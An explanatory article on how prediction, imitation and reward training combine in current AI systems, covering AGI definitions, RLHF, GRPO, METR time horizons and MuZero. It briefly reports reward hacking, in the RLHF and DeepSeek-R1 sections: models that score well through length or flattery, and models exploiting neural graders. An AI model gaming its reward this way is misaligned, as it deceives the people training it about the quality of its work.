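# Combining machine learning, deep learning and reinforcement learning into a general system: what is missing for human-level cognition

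## The three kinds of learning and the standard of human-level cognition

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that deals with programs that improve from data or experience, rather than relying on a person to write every rule. Two well-known parts of it are deep learning, which uses large neural networks, and reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and adjusts its behavior to obtain more reward. People often list the three side by side and ask whether combining them would produce a machine that learns and adapts as a person does. The list is a bit misleading because machine learning already includes the other two.

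Machine learning is the whole field. Deep learning is the family of machine learning methods that use neural networks with many layers. Such a network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose output depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. Decision trees and linear regression also learn from data, but they aren't deep learning. Reinforcement learning is defined by the type of problem, whatever model is used. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes it as learning from the consequences of actions, both rewards and punishments, and treats it as the counterpart of what psychologists call operant conditioning. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a neural network. Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, so a program can keep a table with one number per position and adjust the numbers after each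 win or loss. Chess has far too many positions for a table, but a neural network can take the table's place. This is called deep reinforcement learning, and DeepMind was already applying it to Atari video games more than a decade ago.

So in one sense the combination is not new. It is still an open question which training signals a single system can learn from, and which components (a memory, a planner, an outside program) it needs around the network. Some of the missing abilities may come from enlarging existing systems. Others may need known components in a new arrangement, and some may need a component nobody has invented.

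### Learning from records, learning from play

Suppose a program is to learn chess and there is a large archive of games between strong players. The obvious start is imitation. Each entry in the archive pairs a position $x$ with the move $y$ that the player chose there. The network takes in $x$ and puts out a probability for every legal move. Training searches for the weights that minimize the expected prediction loss:

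$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $D$ is the archive, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs from it, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gave to the move the player made. The negative logarithm turns that probability into a penalty. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01.

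The search itself is gradient descent, a long series of small corrections:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. The program then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, scaling the step by the learning rate $\eta$, a small positive number. In practice, it estimates the gradient from a small random batch of positions, updates the weights, and repeats with the next batch.

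A program with this training plays like the archive, blunders included. Nothing in $L$ has anything to do with winning. For that the program has to play games of its own, and the same network now serves as a policy, the rule that maps a situation to an action. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy. Reinforcement learning looks for weights that maximize the expected discounted reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

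The symbol $\tau$ stands for one whole game, the sequence of positions and moves produced when $\pi_\theta$ plays. The reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, and $T$ is the last step. In chess, the natural choice of reward is zero until the end, then +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a win at step 20 counts as about 0.82 and a win at step 40 as about 0.67, so this mildly favors faster wins.

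The two formulas look alike, but the averages run over different things. The archive $D$ stays the same throughout training, whereas the games in $J$ come from the policy, so every change to the weights changes the data as well. This lets the program discover moves that no player in the archive ever made. It also leaves the program with a single number at the end of a game and no indication of which moves earned it. The simplest remedy is crude:

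$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, R \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the position at step $t$, $a_t$ the move the program made there, and $R$ the discounted reward of the whole game. Every move in a won game becomes more likely, the bad ones too, and every move in a lost game less likely. Only the average over very many games separates good moves from bad, which is a large part of why reinforcement learning from a blank start consumes so much experience. Starting from imitation helps a great deal, since sensible play yields games worth learning from. DeepMind's AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, went through both stages in this order.

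The last update differs little from the one for imitation. Both follow the gradient of the log-probability of a move, but imitation uses the expert's move, while reinforcement learning uses the program's own and multiplies the gradient by $R$. Prediction and reward are therefore easy to combine arithmetically, because both supply corrections to the same set of weights.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights when they release it, which stops both kinds of correction. Large language models can still adapt through in-context learning, which uses information in the current input without changing the weights. For example, a model given the rules of a newly invented chess variant and two sample games may play it quite well. It loses this ability when the text is removed, whereas a person who learned the variant could still play it hours later. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current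 systems learn only during training or in context, and hold that a robustly adaptive system should also acquire and retain new skills over time.

### What "human-level" could mean

The target is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and there is no agreement on how to recognize it. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same, both with OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra in mind. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that no empirical test is generally accepted. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh doubted that there will ever be a single test. But there are at least two serious attempts to spell out what such a test should cover, and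 both start from the study of human minds.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its command of each. To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests, which sorts human ability into broad abilities with many narrow ones beneath them. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The paper gives ten broad abilities ten points each and adapts human test tasks to AI systems. It excludes physical skills. It specifies tasks rather than a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time.

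| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
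| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent access to stored knowledge, without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

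This scheme gives adaptability very little weight. One point out of a hundred, within on-the-spot reasoning, is for "adaptation", the ability to work out an unstated sorting rule from right-or-wrong feedback. Another ten are for memory storage, where a typical task is to format a balance sheet by a standard that came up earlier in the week. GPT-5 received none of these eleven points for learning from feedback or keeping what one has learned.

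These scores describe two models as of October 2025, and AI has advanced a long way since. No later scores appear to exist. The web page that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), a manuscript from September 2026, still uses the 2025 scores. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) reviewed the points GPT-5 missed and judged that ordinary engineering would probably recover nearly all of them. The exception was memory storage, which they thought would require a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, but no upheaval of the field. Adam Khoja, who also co-authored the definition, put the chance that some company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of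 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident, but he gave no new scores.

### The trouble with an average

Readers could take GPT-5's total of 57% to mean that it is a little over halfway to a human mind, and several critics have objected to adding the scores into one total. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

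Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, $n$ is the number of abilities, and the exponent $p$ sets how far strength in one place can make up for weakness in another. At $p = 1$ this is the familiar arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at $p = -1$ the harmonic mean. Take a system with a score of 100 on one ability and 1 on another: the three means are 50.5, 10 and about 2. Fourati averages over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 and arrives at 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. The exact figures don't deserve much weight. A geometric mean with a true zero in it is zero, and Fourati gets 16% for GPT-5 at that point only because a tiny positive floor stands in for the zero. The direction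 is right all the same. If long-term storage went from 0 to 30%, the arithmetic mean would gain a mere three points, which seems far too little for the difference between a mind that can keep new memories and one that can't.

Changing the weights is the other obvious repair, but it works less well than expected. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that abilities should count in proportion to how much else depends on them, with memory storage as the leading example. Yet the paper's illustrative weights, drawn largely from human test data, give storage 7% and reasoning 14%. Applying them to GPT-5's scores raises the total to about 64%. One plausible reason, though this is a guess, is that human factor analysis measures how people differ. Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test can form new memories, so the method provides little evidence about a mind that cannot.

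Reynolds's other proposal, to test again after a delay, is more useful. Repeating the whole battery reveals little, because a frozen model will do about as well on the same kind of reasoning problem tomorrow as today. The delayed test should instead cover what the examiner taught the system during the first session. If the system still has it a day later, without the earlier conversation in its input, it has learned something durable. The psychometric theory leaves the examiner to decide whether to allow that earlier conversation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists memory conditions among the choices left to the examiner, along with the weights and the rule for adding up the scores.

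### Ten faculties and a human sample

Google DeepMind's scheme, by Burnell and colleagues, draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to identify ten faculties, and does not combine them into a single overall score. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (of text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several building blocks.

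Learning is a separate ability from memory here. A system fails at learning if it can recall old facts but cannot take in a correction, and at memory if it takes in the correction but loses it by the following week. Burnell and colleagues divide learning into forming concepts, associating events, learning from reward, learning by watching others, acquiring skills through practice, and learning languages.

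Their test has three stages. Examiners first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so that answers can't leak into training data. They then give the same tasks, with the same conditions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they calculate the share of people the system outperforms on each faculty. By this standard, a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, however well it does on the others.

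The proposal also suits combined systems, because Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than the network alone. They admit that if the system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory.

So far this is a plan for measurement, and the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 competition for new tests and named learning, the ability most at issue in any comparison with human adaptability, as one of five faculties where the gap in evaluation was largest.

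### Having a skill and acquiring one

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued that skill is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can reach almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score may reflect those resources more than the learner's intelligence. For example, two chess programs could perform equally well in a tournament even if one had needed five million practice games and the other only two hundred. On Chollet's view, the program that needed two hundred is much more intelligent, provided it did not start with more chess knowledge.

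Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks depart from what it has met before. Leaving out the weighting terms, his formula divides the difficulty of the generalization by the sum of priors and experience. That sum is hard to estimate for a language model. If a model masters a new board game in ten moves after training on much of what has been written about every other board game, its success can be credited to fast learning or to that earlier training. People also bring a childhood and an evolutionary history to the game, which further complicates the comparison between them and the model.

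The amount of experience a new task takes can be measured, and machines no longer always need more of it than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the benchmark's unfamiliar game environments, the model needed fewer interactions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. But this kind of efficiency doesn't measure retention, since a learner could master a game in ten moves, forget it overnight and still score perfectly. Human adaptability includes retaining skills as well as acquiring them. A person becomes competent at something unfamiliar after modest experience, is still competent weeks later, and builds the next skill on top of it.

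## Prediction followed by reward: how current models are trained

Developers train the most capable general systems so far first by prediction and then by reward, adjusting the same weights throughout. They train a network to predict text and images, then to imitate good answers. Next, they reward it for answers that people prefer and for answers that pass an automatic check. Finally, a surrounding program gives the trained model tools and lets it act.

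### From predicting text to answering questions

Pretraining starts with a network with random weights and a huge amount of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for its V3 model of 2024. The loss is the same as for the chess archive, with the preceding text in place of the position and the next token in place of the move. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the token that comes next. A network that can add will predict the last line of a worked sum better than one that can't, so training for prediction produces abilities that nobody set out to teach. For images, an encoder cuts each picture into patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers in the format the network uses for tokens. The network can then predict a caption from a photograph much as it predicts one sentence from another.

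Training on prediction produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge and will continue any text. If asked for the capital of Kenya, it may answer, or it may write more quiz questions, because quiz questions often come in lists.

DeepMind's Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Zolna and colleagues, 2022), was an earlier attempt to get many kinds of behavior out of one network by prediction alone. DeepMind turned text, images, button presses and the movements of robot joints into a single stream of tokens and trained a network of 1.2 billion weights on it. The same weights could caption a picture, hold a conversation, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of 604 tasks, Gato reached at least half of an expert's score. But most of the experts in the game and control tasks were programs that had each learned their own task by reinforcement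 learning, and Gato only copied them. It received no reward of its own, so it could not learn that another move would have worked better.

To make an assistant out of a base model, developers collect prompts, pair each with a good answer, and continue training with the prediction loss on the answers only. This is called supervised fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used only about 13,000 prompts in this stage for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. That is a tiny amount of data compared with pretraining, and the stage mostly changes which of the base model's many writing styles appears. The resulting model answers questions, but it has the weakness of all models trained by imitation, which is that it has trained only on other people's good answers and not on its own mistakes.

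### Rewarding what people prefer

People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the best one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to a prompt, people rank them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The usual formula turns a difference in scores into a probability:

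$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,a) - R(x,b))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ and $b$ are two answers, and $R$ is the reward model's score. If the reward model scores $a$ at 2.0 and $b$ at 0.5, it predicts that people will choose $a$ about 82% of the time. Training adjusts $R$ until such predictions fit the choices people made. A person then no longer has to judge every answer. The assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from becoming too different from the model that reinforcement learning started with.

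This stage uses some tens of thousands of comparisons to turn a fine-tuned model into one whose answers people like better. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. The reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments, though. Long training against it leads to reward hacking, in which the model produces answers that score well for bad reasons, such as length or flattery.

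### Rewarding what passes a check

Training on mathematics problems with known answers or programming problems with unit tests doesn't require a reward model, since a simple program can check the answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. After training on a collection of these problems, a model solves far more of them than it did before.

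DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the simplest version of prediction followed by reward, in which the company applied rewards directly to its pretrained V3 base model, with no training on example answers in between. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another, weighted equally, for putting its reasoning and result inside the prescribed markers. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the standard algorithm for this kind of training.

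The crude update for chess multiplied every correction by the reward of the whole game. On problems where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, that update would learn only from successes, and it would push as hard on a trivial problem as on a difficult one. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains another network to estimate how well the model ought to be doing, and corrects the model according to how far it beats or misses the estimate. GRPO saves the cost of that network. The model answers the same question $G$ times, and the method compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

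$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is called the advantage. Suppose the model attempts a geometry problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each right answer has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one has $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The update makes every token of the two right answers more likely and every token of the six wrong ones less likely, and it weights each right answer three times as heavily as each wrong one. If only one of the eight attempts were right, its advantage would be +2.65, and if seven were right, each would get +0.38. Rarer successes get more weight, which is sensible because a rare success provides more information.

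The full objective adds two brakes:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a right answer stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more likely, so a single batch can't change the model too much. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

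If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal toward a right answer. This happens often on hard problems. A model with a 2% chance of answering correctly per attempt fails all eight times in 85% of groups ($0.98^8 = 0.85$). GRPO can therefore strengthen only what the model already produces occasionally, so this stage depends on pretraining for the first successes.

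The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. It reached 86.7% when the model's most common answer across several attempts was used. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its working and start over when something seemed wrong, though the training did not reward these habits directly. It also mixed English and Chinese within solutions, since the reward did not discourage this. It was mediocre at ordinary writing.

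The model that the company built for general use, DeepSeek-R1, therefore went through a longer sequence.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The base model and several thousand solutions in a conversational style | A model with readable reasoning |
| Reward | Checkable problems, plus a reward for keeping to one language | A much stronger problem solver |
| Imitation | The best of that model's own solutions, mixed with general writing | A problem solver that can also write |
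| Reward | Checkable problems, plus reward models for helpfulness and safety | The finished DeepSeek-R1 |

The second round of imitation used about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The preferences in the last row came from DeepSeek-V3, not from people ranking answers. The model judged each pair of answers four times, in random order, and the company kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The engineers used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

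### New abilities or steadier old ones

Because GRPO needs occasional successes to learn from, it is unclear whether the reward stage teaches a model anything new or only makes the base model's best behavior its usual behavior. If it does only the latter, more training would not overcome the limits set in pretraining, which would be a serious problem for a system meant to adapt as people do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a single problem with success probability $p$ per attempt,

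$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of a hundred problems on a single attempt, it solves 2 of them on average on the first try. Over 256 attempts, its chance of solving each problem at least once is $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or 99.4%, so it solves about 99 of them. Suppose that after training, the model solves 60 of the problems every time and never solves the other 40. Its single-attempt score has risen from 2% to 60%, but it can no longer solve about 39 problems that the base model could solve within 256 attempts.

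This is close to what Yue and colleagues found, in milder form. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained on verifiable rewards. For programming and problems with pictures, they started from models already trained to follow instructions. The reward-trained versions solved more problems in every comparison when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the starting models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics set Minerva, the base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the first-try score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. A trained model could solve almost no problems that its base model couldn't, and the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave nearly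 the same result.

An obvious objection is that a model given many attempts can succeed by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one about 64% of the time in 1,024 tries. The paper answers this objection reasonably well. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest solvable problems in an easier set and found that the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25. The programming results showed the same pattern, even though guessing a program that passes every test is hopeless. The researchers also raised the randomness of the trained models' output to match the base models', but the gap remained.

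Training on solutions written by a stronger model, known as distillation, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. So in these experiments, models learned new methods by imitation, and training with reward made them use those methods more reliably.

But the training runs were modest, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more of the same training would change the results. Researchers at Nvidia soon tested this. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. They reset the reference copy from time to time so that progress didn't stall. On some puzzles, the starting model failed no matter how many tries it had, while the trained model nearly always succeeded. On several sets of mathematics problems, the gain at large $k$ was small or negative,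 much as Yue and colleagues had reported. However, the starting model wasn't a raw base model, because it had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. In *BroRL*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) continued the training from about 3,000 steps, where progress had leveled off, and improved the model further by sampling hundreds of answers per problem.

Work from 2026 addresses the groups in which every answer is wrong. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that rewards are especially scarce when a model hasn't met a domain or a style of reasoning before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title answers Yue and colleagues, argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. Suppose a problem needs three steps, and the base model gets each right 1% of the time. The full solution then turns up about once in a million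 attempts, so ordinary GRPO would almost never have a correct answer to reward. If training on easier problems first brings each step up to 90%, the full solution turns up 73% of the time. The model would then regularly combine steps that the base model could already do occasionally, but would not have put together in any realistic number of attempts.

The two sides' results perhaps conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. Short training on familiar kinds of problems mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Longer and more varied training can produce solutions that were out of reach in practice, provided that something supplies the first successes. Neither side has shown that reward alone can create an ability in a model with no relevant knowledge, and it's hard to see how it could. Improving reliability is still valuable. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes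 a hundred-step task without error 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time.

### Tools, and tasks that take a day

A trained model on its own only produces text (and sometimes images). To turn it into an agent, developers add a scaffold, an ordinary program that runs a loop. The scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model writes a command, and the scaffold executes it and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit. Running the loop can change the environment, for example by repairing a program, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Developers also use this loop in training, where the agent may take hundreds of steps before the tests run and it receives a reward.

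The best-known measure of what such agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors there timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then ran AI agents on the same ones. A fitted curve gives the chance of success for a task that takes a person time $t$, and can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

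where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer (it has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in GRPO). At $t = h$ the chance is one half, and $h$ is called the 50% time horizon. In March 2025 the horizon of the best models was about 50 minutes, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In a note on the method's limits, one of the paper's main authors at METR (2026) put the growth over the next nine months at about sixfold, which works out at a doubling every three and a half months. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. When Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's evidence that November, they included much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving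 exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

This is an impressive record for models trained by prediction, imitation and reward. A time horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR reports that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

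The trend is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Measured human times are also scarce for the long tasks that now matter most. In the enlarged set of January 2026, METR (2026) had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Nor does multiplying the human time by a given factor always make a task harder for a machine by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

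The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. METR's standard set consists mainly of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria for success. In the note on the method's limits, the METR author observed that anything a program can grade can also serve as a training environment, and that it is hard to make gradable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities to some degree. According to the same note, horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. For making coffee in the real world, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about two minutes. Newer models have since overtaken the ones measured, but the figures illustrate how uneven the profile of abilities can be. The research group Epoch AI likewise found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where results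 are easy to check.

In its November update, METR tested models on some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, although the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI got similar results when it tested six leading models on its own office work and graded them by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

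OpenAI found a gap of this kind internally. According to Newsroom America, its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set, though people disagree on how to interpret the difference. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) sharpens the contrast by requiring 80% reliability. Its figures imply a time horizon of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, against 26.7 hours in a projection from benchmarks. The comparison is a bit unfair to METR, since the larger number is extrapolated from a general capability index rather than measured by METR, and staff may give an agent tasks that nobody could complete. Still, several independent sources now suggest that prediction followed by reward has progressed furthest where rewards are exact and easy to compute, and that tasks without an automatic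 check lag behind.

### Where the recipe breaks

In current training, engineers mostly decide which kind of learning happens when, though there is a proposal to automate this. DeepSeek's engineers noticed that the model mixed languages, so they added a reward for the share of words in the right language, accepted a slight loss of performance, and put a round of imitation before the reward training. They also chose when to go back to imitation and for how many steps to rely on the reward models. A person learning to cook makes such choices herself, switching between reading, watching and practicing many times in an evening as difficulties come up.

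Reward also provides very little information for the computing it uses. A grade of right or wrong supplies at most one bit, and less when the outcome is predictable (0.81 bits at a success rate of 25%, and 0.14 at 2%). DeepSeek's bare training run graded 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps, or some 5.3 million answers. The grades for correctness would fit in less than a megabyte, though a single answer could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to twice that. In pretraining, by contrast, the model learns from predicting every token. The comparison is not quite fair, because most of what a model learns from a token concerns wording, while each grade bears directly on what the developer wants. But the problem gets worse as tasks get longer, since a day of software work graded only as pass or fail still yields at most one bit. Grading the individual steps would help if the grader were reliable,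 but DeepSeek avoided neural graders for reasoning because it had seen models learn to exploit them.

Learning stops at release, when the weights are frozen. METR's procedure, for example, runs an agent six times on each task, and every run begins with the same weights and no record of the others. This independence is useful for the statistics, but it means the agent gains nothing from its earlier attempts, whereas a contractor debugging the same system for the sixth time would be very quick.

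## Learned world models and planning

The reward training described so far is model-free. It makes an action more likely if reward followed it, and does not require predicting what the action will do. The result resembles the habit of a delivery driver who has learned by repetition to turn left at the church. The habit gets him to the depot quickly, but it fails if the bridge beyond the church closes. A driver who knows the map can work out another route in her head before setting off. Her map is a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Planning means using a world model to choose an action.

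Habits are fast, but changing them takes a lot of new experience. Planning with a model of the world takes computation at every decision, and errors in the model lead to bad plans. The model's big advantage is that it still works when the goal changes. Oh (2026) makes the same point about machines in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*: a model-free learner usually has to start again on a new task, while knowledge of how the environment behaves carries over. Programmers can write a world model for chess by hand because the rules are exact, but nobody can write one for a kitchen, so a general system would have to learn it.

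### MuZero: searching with a learned model

DeepMind's MuZero learns a model of a game and plans with it. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three networks and trained them together:

$$s^0 = h(o), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The first network, $h$, encodes the observation $o$, such as the current board, as a hidden state $s^0$, a long list of numbers. The second, $g$, takes a hidden state and a candidate move $a^k$ and predicts the immediate reward $r^k$ and the next hidden state. The third, $f$, takes a hidden state and predicts a probability for each move ($p^k$) and the value ($v^k$), an estimate of the rewards still to come. By applying $g$ repeatedly, the program can look several moves ahead without making moves on the real board. The hidden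 states only have to lead to correct predictions of reward, value and good moves, so they don't have to contain a picture of the board.

To choose a move, MuZero grows a tree of imagined positions. Each simulation starts from the current position and works downward, taking at every position the move with the highest score:

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average value the search has found after move $a$, $P(a)$ is the probability from $f$, $N$ is the number of visits to the position, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and $c$ is close to constant. Suppose a position has had 100 visits and $c$ is 1.25. A move with $Q = 0.50$, $P = 0.6$ and 60 tries scores 0.62. Another move with $Q = 0.45$, $P = 0.1$ and only 3 tries scores 0.76, so the search tries the second move next. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program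 adds it, estimates its value with $f$, and updates the averages for the moves that led there. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, then picks a move with probability proportional to its number of visits.

Training uses the stored games. The program takes a position from one of them, encodes it, applies $g$ to the next five moves of the real game, and compares its predictions with what happened. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss is

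$$\ell = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\ell^{r}(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^{v}(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\right]$$

where $u$ is the observed reward, $z$ the result of the game (or, in Atari, the next few rewards plus an estimate of the rest), and $\pi$ the share of visits that the search gave each move. Say $f$ gave a knight move a probability of 10%, but the search spent 480 of its 800 simulations on it. The training target for that move is then 60%, and the next search starts from a better guess. So planning gradually turns into habit, and better habits make the next round of planning more effective.

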